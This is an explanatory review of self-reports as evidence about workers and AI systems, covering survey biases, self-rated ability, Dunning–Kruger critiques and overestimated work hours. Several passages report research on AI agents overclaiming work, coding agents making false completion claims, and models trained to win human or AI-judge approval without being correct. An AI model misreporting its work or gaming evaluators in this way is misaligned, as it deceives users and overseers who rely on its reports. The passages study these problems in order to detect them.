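# Self-reports of effort, performance and improvement as evidence about workers and AI systems

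## What a self-report claims and how it can be checked

A self-report is a statement by a person or an AI model about its own actions, ability, change, reasons or internal states. Examples include a timesheet, the self-assessment in a yearly appraisal, a pupil's account of how hard she studies, and a message from a coding agent (an AI model that edits files and runs commands for a user) saying that a job is done. Employers, researchers and governments collect self-reports because asking costs very little, while measuring often costs a great deal. Asking is a useful substitute only if the answer gives the information a measurement would have given, which depends on what the statement claims.

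Researchers check a self-report against an independent measurement, called the criterion measure. The measurement they need depends on the claim. If a worker says "I worked 50 hours last week", an employer with door records or computer logs could add up the hours. If a colleague says "this tool made me twice as fast", the claim compares the time a job took with the time the same job would have taken without the tool. Nobody did that job without the tool, so an outsider can only estimate the second time, for instance by allowing the tool on some jobs and forbidding it on others at random, as one trial with software developers did.

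### Five things a report can be about

The simplest self-reports state amounts, such as hours worked, emails sent or files read. To report an amount correctly, a worker needs a memory or record of every episode and a rule for what counts, such as whether a phone call on the train is work, and then has to add the episodes up. A log or diary can supply episodes the worker has forgotten.

To judge their own level of ability, as in "I am a good negotiator", people need to know their results and have a standard to compare them with. A translator who works alone may know exactly which texts give her trouble but not whether other translators struggle with the same ones. Such claims are usually checked against tests and ratings by outside judges.

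To report a change, a person has to compare two levels on the same scale, usually recalling the earlier one. Their standard for judging may have changed in the meantime. *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) describes an older experiment in which people rated their interviewing skills before and after a training course, and afterward also rated how good they had been at the start. These retrospective ratings were lower than the original ones, apparently because the course had taught people what good interviewing was. Outside judges' ratings of performance agreed better with the change measured from the retrospective ratings than with the change measured from the original ones.

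The claim about the tool is a counterfactual judgement, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Someone who has done many similar jobs without the tool has a basis for this estimate, but she must remember how long those jobs took and judge whether they were as hard as this one.

The remaining kind of self-report names a cause or an internal state, such as "I chose this supplier for its delivery times", "I am tired", or a language model's "I am unsure about this answer". To report these accurately, the reporter needs access to the process that produced the decision, or to the state itself. An experimenter can sometimes check a stated cause by varying it and seeing whether the decision changes. Many internal states have no agreed measurement, in people or in machines.

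Everyday sentences often combine these kinds of claim. A manager who says "The course made me a better manager" claims that they have a certain level of skill now, that they had less before, and that they would not have improved without the course. They may be right about their current skill and their improvement but wrong about the effect of the course.

### Not knowing and not telling

A self-report can be false because the reporter lacks the information, or because the reporter has it and gives a different answer. These problems need largely different remedies. A promise of anonymity may persuade someone to disclose a fact they are hiding, but it doesn't help someone who never knew it. Keeping a diary helps people who would otherwise forget, though they can still lie in it.

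The distinction is hard to apply to AI agents because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to know something and withhold it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoid having to guess at an agent's intention by counting a response as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, for example when an agent claims to have read a file that it never opened.

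### How human reports go wrong

Lira and colleagues summarise the steps that survey researchers identify in answering a question. A respondent interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgement, fits it to the answer options and, if they have a motive, edits the result. Different biases enter at different steps.

Anyone who asks "how many times did you ...?" assumes that people can recall each occasion and count. For routine behaviour they mostly cannot, because the occasions blend together in memory, so they estimate a plausible number instead. In the interviews behind *Cognitive Testing of Items Measuring Movement Behaviours in Young Children*, parents estimated a child's screen time by multiplying the length of a favourite programme by the number of episodes watched in a day.

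Hansen, Larsen and Gundersen (2021) showed in *Reporting on one's behavior* that people's estimates of their own behaviour can depend on a number mentioned just before the question. In June 2020 they had the polling firm Gallup ask 1,001 Danes how often they had washed or sanitised their hands the day before. One group first had to say whether the number was above or below 3, and another whether it was above or below 30. The first group reported 10.9 washes on average and the second 18.1. Respondents who could count the episodes would not have needed the hint. The hints made less difference to a similar question about close contacts, where hints of 3 and 15 gave averages of 6.7 and 8.7 people. Hansen and colleagues conclude that people often cannot report routine behaviour at all, and that the wish to look good is only a secondary problem. Their experiment does not establish this by itself,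 because nobody observed the handwashing. It shows that the hint affected the answers, and for the stronger conclusion they rely on earlier studies that compared answers with records.

Even people who count episodes one by one tend to report too few, because people forget real events more often than they invent false ones, as *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* points out. So nobody can tell whether a figure is too high or too low merely from knowing that it is a self-report.

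Differences in reference groups distort how people interpret a question and judge their answer. People decide whether "I am a hard worker" describes them by comparing themselves with those around them. Lira and colleagues call this distortion reference bias and studied it in 229,685 adolescents. Among 206,589 Mexican students, those with better grades rated themselves higher in perseverance, but those whose schoolmates had better grades rated themselves lower. In an American school district, the effect came from pupils who shared classes with the respondent, and the grades of other pupils at the school made no difference. Pupils with high-achieving classmates also had a stricter idea of what "a lot of homework" meant. Reference bias can occur without dishonesty, so even a perfect lie detector would not detect it.

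In a third study, of 1,278 students at 15 American high schools, students who rated their own self-control higher than their schoolmates rated theirs were more likely to finish college within six years (an odds ratio of 1.17, where 1 would mean no relation). But students at schools with higher average self-ratings were less likely to do so (0.64). A behavioural test, in which students could do dull subtraction problems or play Tetris and watch videos, predicted graduation in the same direction both within schools (1.17) and between them (1.58). The sample included only 15 schools, and students were not randomly assigned to them, so other differences between the schools may contribute to these results. Lira and colleagues also warn that behavioural tasks are much noisier than questionnaires. Still, anyone who had validated the questionnaire within one school and then used it to rank the schools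 would have tended to rank those with lower college graduation rates higher.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, arises mainly when people edit their answers before giving them. People overstate their voting and charity, understate their drug use, and admit more in anonymous questionnaires than in interviews. Self-enhancement looks similar from outside but happens earlier. The person sincerely holds too good an opinion of herself, so anonymity does not correct it. In 1991 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus built a questionnaire that scores the two tendencies separately. A well-known weakness of such scales is that people who really are honest and dutiful also score high, so a correction for "desirable answers" can penalize them for true statements.

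Demand effects occur when people adjust their answers to what the questioner seems to want. A participant who guesses a study's hypothesis may try to be a good subject by confirming it, and an employee whose manager has just bought an expensive tool can guess which answer the manager would welcome. The approved answer depends on who is asking, whereas social desirability follows general norms. Researchers counter demand effects by hiding the hypothesis from participants and, if possible, from the people who question them.

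Incentives can influence what people report. A consultant who bills by the hour gains from reporting more hours, and an employee who has automated half his job may gain from not mentioning it. Even small stakes could matter. *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, a survey study of paid research participants, starts from the concern that people will hide careless answering if they think admitting it could exclude them from future paid studies.

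One way to get around such motives is to ask people about others. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, some participants reported their own bad habits and others estimated the habits of fellow participants. This method assumes that people base their estimates of others on themselves but have less reason to flatter others. The estimates are only as reliable as that assumption, and someone with a low opinion of other people will overestimate their bad habits.

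### Two sources of error peculiar to language models

Some human biases have counterparts in language models. Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predict less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked the same question about AI agents in general. Models also have two sources of error that come from how developers build them.

A language model's self-report can be an imitation of how people describe themselves. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, nearly all of it by people and full of sentences beginning with "I". In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small OLMo 2 model, already trained as an assistant, to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 attempts it described a human life, with walks by a river and jogging in the park. The model's more machine-like statements can also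 be traced to its training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" is absent from one of the large text collections Šekrst searched and occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in another. It occurs more than 2,000 times per billion in the small set of example dialogues that developers use to teach the model to act as an assistant. Neither kind of statement requires the model to inspect itself. Šekrst studied models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial assistants, and leaves open whether a large assistant would write its diary as an AI.

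The other source is training that rewards the appearance of success. After the first phase, developers commonly train a model to produce answers that human raters, or a program imitating them, will approve, and raters approve what looks right to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems, before and after such training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely rose. Among wrong answers to the reading questions, the share that people accepted went from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment. The models were small, even for that time, and the judges were in a hurry, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The judges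 also rated answers rather than reports about work, but training for approval puts the same pressure on both.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, connect agents' false completion claims to evaluators who credit a stated success without opening the records, and so reward the report rather than the work. They cite a simulator from the Qwen-AgentWorld project whose task was to predict what software tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without changing its accuracy. A human employee can also learn to please the boss, but a model can pick up the habit directly from the training that makes it useful.

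### Reliability, validity, tracking and level

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but wrong, and a questionnaire can likewise give consistent results without measuring its intended subject at all.

Self-reports can be highly consistent and still have little relation to observed behaviour, as Contreras (2026) found in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras put 300 statements about typical assistant behaviour to 25 language models, 30 times each, and the answers fell into five traits such as caution and wordiness. Every trait scored .93 or more on a common index of internal consistency that runs up to 1. Then 151 people rated how the models behaved in open-ended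 conversations. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was .09, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no linear relation.

Validity itself has parts that can come apart. Tracking is how well reports order cases correctly, and researchers usually express it as a correlation with the criterion measure. Level bias is the average amount by which reports lie above or below that measure. Suppose four people start using a new tool and each underestimates the change in working time by exactly 30 percentage points:

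| | True change in time taken | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | −10% | −40% |
| Ben | 0% | −30% |
| Carla | +10% | −20% |
| David | +20% | −10% |

The correlation is 1, but every report is wrong, and all four say that they got faster when only Anna did. A manager could use these reports as they stand to find out whom the tool suits best, but one who relied on them to decide whether to buy it would expect an average saving of 25% and get a loss of 5%. If all four had instead reported taking 5% longer, the average would have been right, but the reports would not have shown who gained.

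A constant error of 30 points would be easy to subtract once measured, but real errors are seldom constant. In the Danish survey, changing one preceding question moved the share of people who reported more than ten handwashes a day from 52% to 86%. According to Hansen and colleagues, a fall in the same kind of figure from 73% to 63% had earlier informed the government's decision to keep the country in lockdown. A biased question can still show trends if the bias holds steady, but this steadiness needs evidence, and people's idea of a normal answer may well shift with the news.

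When self-reports state a confidence, they can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the jobs it calls "80% certain to work" will work. Well-calibrated reports can still be unhelpful. An agent that finishes 60% of its jobs and reports 60% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from the reports which jobs it finished.

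### Correcting for noise

Low correlations do not always mean bad reports, because the criterion measure has errors of its own. A single test on a single day, or a rating by two tired judges, contains a good deal of chance. Chance errors widen the spread of the scores without adding anything to what the report and the criterion have in common, and the correlation shrinks. If reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not chance, the shrinkage has an exact size, and the formula that undoes it goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

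r_true = r_observed / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx is the reliability of the report and r_yy is the reliability of the criterion measure. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.50, the denominator is √0.40, or about 0.63, and the corrected correlation is about 0.47.

In Contreras's data, self-reported wordiness correlated .40 with human ratings, and correcting for the ratings' low reliability (.31) raises that figure to .71. With only 25 models, however, the range of uncertainty around the original .40 included zero, and the correction does not remove that uncertainty. The correction also cannot make a self-report informative if it does not track the ratings. Human raters agreed most about caution, with a reliability of .62, but self-reported caution correlated −.14 with their ratings before correction and −.18 after it.

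The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent of each other and of the true values. If a worker fills in both the questionnaire and the diary used to check it, her misjudgements will appear in both, the observed correlation will be too high, and the correction will raise it further. Correcting for both reliabilities is appropriate when the question is whether two underlying qualities are related. Someone who wants to use the report in place of the measurement should correct only for the criterion's reliability, because the report will still contain its noise when it is used. In the example this gives 0.30 / √0.50, or about 0.42. No version of the formula corrects level bias.

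### How far one report should move a belief

Correlations describe a whole set of reports, but a user with a single message saying "done" needs to know how much that message raises the probability that the job is finished. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how often the message appears when the job is finished compared with how often it appears when the job is unfinished.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks an agent is as likely as not to have finished a job, and that the agent reports "done" for 95% of finished jobs and 60% of unfinished ones. Out of 100 finished and 100 unfinished jobs, the user would receive 95 true reports of completion and 60 false ones. A report of "done" therefore raises the probability that the job is finished from 50% to 95 / 155, or about 61%, even though the agent reports nearly all of its successes. If the agent reported "done" for only 5% of unfinished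 jobs, the probability would be 95%.

An admission of failure from the same agent is much stronger evidence. The agent admits failure on 5 of the 100 finished jobs and 40 of the 100 unfinished ones, so an admission lowers the probability that the job is finished from 50% to about 11%. Asking "are you sure?" adds little if the agent tends to repeat itself, because whatever caused a false "done" will probably also cause a false "yes". Opening the files or running the tests provides evidence with a different source of error.

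A report that appears equally often whether it is true or false is not evidence either way. Šekrst's argument about machine consciousness amounts to a claim that current reports are nearly this uninformative. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence for an inner state only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on that state. The small OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts when asked plainly, and asserted it in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. If training and phrasing determine the answer, the denials are no better as evidence than the assertions.

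## People's ratings of their own ability and job performance

Researchers have compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades and supervisors' ratings in thousands of studies. Mabe and West's 1982 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) covered 55 of them. Across 267 results, the average correlation between self-rating and performance was .29, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of .25. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined this meta-analysis with 21 others, on subjects from school work to sport, and also found an average of .29. All 22 averages were positive, and 21 were between .09 and .39. Zell and Krizan gave equal weight to each meta-analysis, some of which shared studies, so .29 is a rough central value.

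### How much a correlation of .29 tells

Imagine picking two people at random and guessing that the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer. If ratings and performance both follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the guess is right with probability

½ + arcsin(r) / π

When self-ratings correlate with performance at r = .29, the person with the higher self-rating in a random pair is the better performer about 59% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. If an employer invited the half of a large applicant pool with the higher self-ratings, about 59% of those invited would be in the top half by performance. Even a very high self-rating should change the employer's estimate of an applicant's performance only a little. Applicants whose self-ratings are higher than those of 84% of the others will on average perform better than about 61% of them.

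Random errors in the tests and questionnaires explain only part of the weak correlation between self-ratings and performance. Ten meta-analyses reported correlations with and without a correction for these errors, and the correction raised the average from .27 to .35. At .35, the person with the higher self-rating is also the better performer in 61% of pairs. The correlations don't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, but Zell and Krizan point to other research suggesting that overrating is more common.

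### When people judge themselves more accurately

People rate their own specific skills more accurately than their broad abilities. In seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, specific self-ratings correlated .28 with performance and general ones correlated .18. A basketball player who rates her free throws has to think about how many went in. If she rates her athletic ability, she can decide which sports count, and may choose the ones she is good at.

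Self-ratings are also more accurate when people are told whom to compare themselves with. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (Freund and Kasten, 2012) combined 41 studies of self-estimated intelligence and found a correlation of .33 with test scores, which was higher when the question named a comparison group. According to *Self-evaluations in adult education and training*, Mabe and West had already recommended wording that stresses comparison with others over vague labels such as "above average". Naming a group removes some of the ambiguity behind the reference bias that Lira and colleagues found in schools, though respondents still need to know how well that group performs.

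Feedback probably makes people's ratings of their own ability a good deal more accurate. The highest correlation between self-ratings and performance in Zell and Krizan's collection was .63, for language skills, and the lowest was .09, for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions. This means that if two people are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 72% of the time for language skills and 53% of the time for nonverbal skills. Zell and Krizan suggest that people constantly find out how good their language is, but seldom learn whether someone they suspected of lying really was. The figure for language skills may be too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 participants, reports a correlation of .47. That correlation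 depended, among other things, on whether participants had training and whether they had stated criteria to apply.

The correlation between people's ratings of their ability and their performance was .32 for familiar tasks and .26 for unfamiliar ones. It was .32 for simple tasks and .20 for the most complex ones. Each comparison rests on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

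People rated themselves about as accurately after taking the test (.29) as before it (.27), perhaps because those with a low opinion of themselves find the same test harder. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) studied self-assessed knowledge in education and workplace training. Even when learners practised assessing themselves and received feedback on their assessments, their self-assessments were more closely related to their motivation than to what they had learned.

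People may also rate themselves more carefully if they expect someone to check. Zell and Krizan list accountability to others among the remedies that deserve study. Selectors can create it by warning candidates that their self-ratings could be compared with other data about them. Fox and Dinur examined the effect of such a warning in *Validity of Self‐Assessment*, a study of 357 young men competing for a place on a prestigious military course. The warning can help only against deliberate exaggeration.

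### Workers and their supervisors

Employers seldom have a test of how well someone does a whole job, so studies of self-rated job performance mostly compare workers' ratings of themselves with their supervisors' ratings. Harris and Schaubroeck combined 36 results in 1988, and Zell and Krizan list the average correlation between the two ratings as .22. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined 115 samples with 37,752 people and also found a correlation of .22, or .34 after correction for measurement error. A correlation of .22 means that in about 57% of pairs of workers, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher supervisor rating.

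Workers also rated themselves higher than their supervisors did, which personnel researchers call leniency. In Heidemeier and Moser's Western samples, the gap averaged 0.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average self-rating is higher than about 63% of supervisors' ratings. The gap varied with the circumstances of the rating and the format and content of the scale.

Both results rely on supervisors' ratings as the standard, but supervisors disagree with each other. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran and colleagues, 1996) found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's overall performance correlate only .52. Two supervisors would therefore agree on which of two workers is better in about 67% of pairs. *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis by Conway and Huffcutt (1997),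 found that subordinates rating their boss agree even less, with an average reliability of .30, compared with .50 for supervisors.

This disagreement limits how closely any self-rating could match a supervisor's rating. Even if workers knew exactly how a large panel of supervisors would rate them on average, their self-ratings would correlate only √.52, or about .72, with one supervisor's ratings. The observed correlation of .22 is far lower, so disagreement among supervisors cannot explain most of the gap between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings. Correcting for that disagreement gives .22 / √.52, or about .31, which is close to the average of .30 that Zell and Krizan found between self-ratings and objective performance measures. They found .22 when the measure was another person's judgement, so workers may know themselves about as well as other people know themselves, and their correlation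 may be lower only because supervisors' ratings are a noisier measure.

The correction cannot remove errors that all supervisors share. If none of a hospital's managers work at night, they may all undervalue a nurse who handles night-time emergencies well, and a panel of them would be consistently wrong. Ratings by colleagues offer a partial check. *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions*, a meta-analysis of ratings by supervisors and peers, found that raters at the same level of an organisation disagree as much as raters at different levels. After allowing for the difficulty of rating, it also found that supervisors and peers judge the same underlying thing when they rate overall performance or productivity. Supervisors' ratings therefore seem to reflect more than a manager's point of view, although colleagues can share a manager's prejudices.

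A gap of 0.32 standard deviations between workers' self-ratings and their supervisors' lower ratings could arise because workers are lenient with themselves, supervisors are harsh, or both. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device*, however, recreated the conditions under which Mabe and West had found self-ratings most accurate, and found no leniency and some agreement with supervisors. It attributes part of that agreement to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone colours the rating of every separate quality. Two raters with the same general impression would then agree on the details without having observed them.

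### The Dunning–Kruger experiments

An average level of overrating can hide large differences between people. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed that the least skilled people overrate themselves most because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to see what is wrong with them.

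Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with students at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and were scored by how closely they agreed with professional comedians. The other studies used 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test (45 students), 20 grammar questions (84 students) and ten logic puzzles about cards (140 students). Students then estimated their percentile, the share of fellow students they had beaten. In the last three studies, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by actual score and compared each quarter's average estimates with its average results.

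| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The results for jokes were similar. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th. Low scorers also overestimated how many of their own answers were right, so misjudging other students cannot be the whole explanation. On the card puzzles, the bottom quarter thought they had solved an average of 5.5 out of ten but had solved 0.3.

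Kruger and Dunning had a different explanation for why the top quarter underestimated their rank, which was that good students knew roughly how many answers they had right but assumed that others had done equally well. To test this, the researchers invited back the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study and had each student mark five tests by fellow students. The top quarter's marks correlated .66 with the true scores, and the bottom quarter's .37. After seeing other people's work, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs.

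In the study with card puzzles, a random half of the students took a lesson of about ten minutes in this kind of logic, and the rest did an unrelated task. All of them then reviewed their own answers and marked the ones they thought were right. Among students in the bottom quarter, those who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The trained students in this quarter also lowered their average estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

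Kruger and Dunning expected incompetence to go unnoticed in some skills but not all, namely those where knowing how to do something is nearly the same as doing it, as in grammar. A bad golfer, by contrast, can see where the ball went. To overrate themselves, people also need to know enough to think they have an answer, so few overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

### The statistical objection

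Critics argue that the same graph would appear if skilled and unskilled people had equal insight into their own performance, partly because luck affects test scores. A student who makes unlucky guesses on a test is more likely to land in the bottom quarter, and a fair estimate of her usual ability will then look like an overestimate. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measure to have less extreme scores on another that is imperfectly related to it.

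Regression also arises when people have only a rough idea of how they did, because their guesses then stay close to a common default. Kruger and Dunning conceded that regression virtually guarantees that the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves. But they argued that regression alone would produce equally large errors among the top scorers, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as those at the top.

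That reply fails if people in general also think they are better than average. Suppose, for illustration, that someone of exactly average performance places herself at the 65th percentile, and that each point of actual rank above or below 50 raises or lowers the estimate by 0.3 points. The same rule applies to everyone. The bottom quarter, with an average rank of 12.5, will guess 65 − 0.3 × 37.5, or about 54. The top quarter, with an average rank of 87.5, will guess about 76. The bottom quarter guesses about 41 points too high and the top quarter about 11 points too low, a ratio of nearly four to one. Both guesses are within three points of what Kruger and Dunning found with the card puzzles.

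The limits of the scale add to the Dunning–Kruger effect. A student with no correct answers can err only by guessing too high. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its explanation on such limits.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for a pattern that a statistical artefact would not produce. They had 929 people from the general community estimate their own intelligence and take an intelligence test. If less intelligent people have less insight into their own intelligence, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the line that best predicts self-estimates from test scores, or the line should bend. They found about the same amount of scatter at every level of intelligence, and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* later reported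 a similarly negative result for creative ability.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, replied that the equal scatter probably resulted from how they had recoded the self-estimates. Participants had marked one of 25 columns, in five groups labelled from "very low" to "very high". Researchers have to assign each column a value in IQ points, and their choice affects how far off each person appears to be. *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises this scale. Scatter around a fitted line shows how much people of similar ability differ in their self-estimates, so it would not reveal an error that all low scorers made to the same degree.

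McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, avoided both difficulties by asking for confidence after every question. They published their plan before collecting data, and had 151 students and graduates choose which of two shapes completed a pattern. A first set of 48 puzzles measured skill. In a second set of 90, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their score and rank. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more (a correlation of −.57 between skill and error for rank, and −.43 for score). Luck in the first set could not affect errors in the second, so the pattern is not just a result of sorting people by a lucky or unlucky test.

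The confidence ratings are evidence against Kruger and Dunning's explanation of the effect. Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning had said. But they had less information about the puzzles, and they used it about as well as good performers used theirs. They were also less confident on average. McIntosh and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the errors in people's overall estimates, and found that nearly all of the effect came from performance itself. People's guesses fell within a fairly narrow range, and poor performers' actual scores were further below it.

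The training experiment is still evidence that people can recognise their mistakes once they learn the rule they had missed. It does not establish the disputed claim that missing the rule made low scorers misjudge themselves more than other participants did. Whether missing a rule has this effect may also depend on the task. Students who solved almost none of the card puzzles but believed they had solved half were probably applying a wrong rule that seemed right to them. This is less likely with two-option puzzles, where an unsure participant knows she is guessing.

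Low scorers do overrate themselves under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If they are following a wrong rule, they need to be taught the right one, whereas if they are guessing from an optimistic default, showing them their results may be enough.

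## Reported hours, effort and technology use

Hours of work should be easier to report than ability, since everyone agrees on what an hour is. The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly labour survey, asks about 60,000 households how many hours each worker usually works and how many they worked in a particular week. Economists measure productivity by dividing output by hours worked, so errors in these answers can affect official statistics.

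### Weekly hours and time diaries

Researchers often check these answers against time diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer takes people through the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and records when each activity started and stopped. Respondents don't have to add anything up, and their activities must fit into 24 hours. The survey recruits from households that have recently finished the labour survey and also asks respondents about their usual hours, so researchers can compare estimates and diaries from the same people.

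One day's diary is too little to estimate a person's week from, so researchers average the diaries for each day of the week and add the seven averages. If people worked an average of 7 hours on Monday, 8 on each of the next three days, 6 on Friday, 3 on Saturday and none on Sunday, the group's average week is 40 hours. Researchers cannot use this method to check whether a particular respondent's estimate was right.

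*The overestimated workweek?* (Robinson and Bostrom, 1994) compared people's estimates of their work hours with their time diaries in surveys from 1965, 1975 and 1985. The estimates were too high, and the gap was largest among people who reported the longest weeks. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) reported the same pattern for 2003–07, when estimates averaged over 39 hours and diaries about 36. The journalist Vanderkam cites some of Robinson's figures for long weeks in the *WSJ*. In one set, people who claimed 75 hours or more averaged 54.9 in their diaries. In the 2006–07 set, those who claimed 70 or more averaged 58.8. *Government Executive* (2012) wrote that people who claim 75 hours "actually work more like 50 hours".

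Frazis and Stewart (2004), two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, disagreed in *What can time-use data tell us about hours of work?* They pointed out that the labour survey asks about the week containing the 12th of the month, which the government chose because it usually has no holidays, while the diaries cover nearly the whole year. Among people whose usual hours had barely changed between the two surveys, those with diaries from outside these weeks had reported 38.3 hours of actual work in the labour survey and recorded 36.8 in their diaries. Those with diaries from these weeks had reported 39.3 and recorded 38.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

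Ten years later, Frazis and Stewart, in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, also found errors in the main table that Robinson and colleagues had published. In one column, the average for all workers was 43.5 hours, but the averages for women and men were 43.9 and 46.7, which is impossible. Robinson could not find the programs that had produced the table. Frazis and Stewart recalculated it from the same surveys:

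| Question | Reported hours minus diary hours |
|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in the diary survey | +3.7 |
| Usual hours, asked in the labour survey | +2.0 |
| Hours actually worked in the reference week, all diaries | +0.2 |
| The same, diaries from reference weeks only | −0.9 |

Choosing the right week therefore changes the result by about an hour, but it doesn't explain why people overstate their usual hours. Frazis and Stewart suggest that respondents give their most common week instead of their average one. Someone who works 40 hours in most weeks and takes an occasional day off can truthfully say "usually 40" and still average less. Respondents also get more help with the question about actual hours, because the interviewer asks about usual hours, then about any time off and overtime in that week, before asking for the total.

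Frazis and Stewart also explain why the gap grows with reported hours. Suppose that equal numbers of people really work 40, 50 and 60 hours. In each group, a third report 10 hours too few, a third report correctly and a third report 10 hours too many. Sorting everyone by what they reported gives:

| Reported hours | True average | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 40 | 45 | −5 |
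| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 55 | +5 |
| 70 | 60 | +10 |

In this example, people who really work long hours are no more likely to exaggerate than anyone else. People who report 70 hours have overestimated because only an upward error could produce a report that high. Doubting a claim of 75 hours is still sensible, but the overestimates among high reports are not evidence that hard-working people exaggerate more.

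Jerry Jacobs had made the related point in *Measuring Time at Work* (1998) that someone who has just had an unusually long week will probably have a more normal one when the diary is taken. Robinson and colleagues replied with diaries that 1,796 Belgian workers had kept for seven consecutive days, which showed the same pattern. Whole-week diaries average out much of the chance variation between days, but Robinson and colleagues again sorted people by their reported hours, so ordinary misreporting would still have produced the pattern. They also pointed out that the average gap had risen from 1.3 hours in 1965 to 6.2 in 1985 and later fallen to 2.4. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain changes in an average. They suspect that irregular schedules have left workers with fewer fixed points to estimate from.

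Time diaries are also self-reports. People may fill gaps in their memory with what they normally do, and an hour of gossip at the office counts as work if the respondent calls it work. The result also depends on the definition of work. Frazis and Stewart found an average work week of 37.6 hours when they counted only paid work, and 40.9 when they counted everything between the start of the first spell of work and the end of the last. A worker who runs errands for two hours in the middle of the day could reasonably include those hours or leave them out.

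Employers' records would be more independent, but many employers don't keep them for salaried staff. Frazis and Stewart describe an earlier study in which workers reported 3.9% more hours than their employers did. The difference was 11% for managers and professionals, whose employers had probably just given the length of a standard week. Another study, of hourly-paid union members with stable schedules at a single firm, found very little error on average.

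### Activities without a timetable

People misjudge the time they spend on activities without fixed hours by much more. Robinson and colleagues describe a survey from 1998–2001 in which men estimated that they did 23 hours of housework a week but recorded 10 in their diaries. Women estimated 32 hours and recorded 17. Adding chores done alongside something else to the diary totals narrowed the gap by only two or three hours. Asking about yesterday instead of last week did not help either, even though the diary covered the same day.

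The errors often make respondents look better. Americans estimated that they volunteered twice as much as they had recorded in their diaries and spent 50% more time at religious services, but that they slept less and had far less free time. Robinson and colleagues think social desirability contributes to these errors, though some people may have counted the drive to church as time at services. When researchers ask for estimates of all daily activities, the total often exceeds the 168 hours in a week, partly because people count the same hour twice when they do two things at once.

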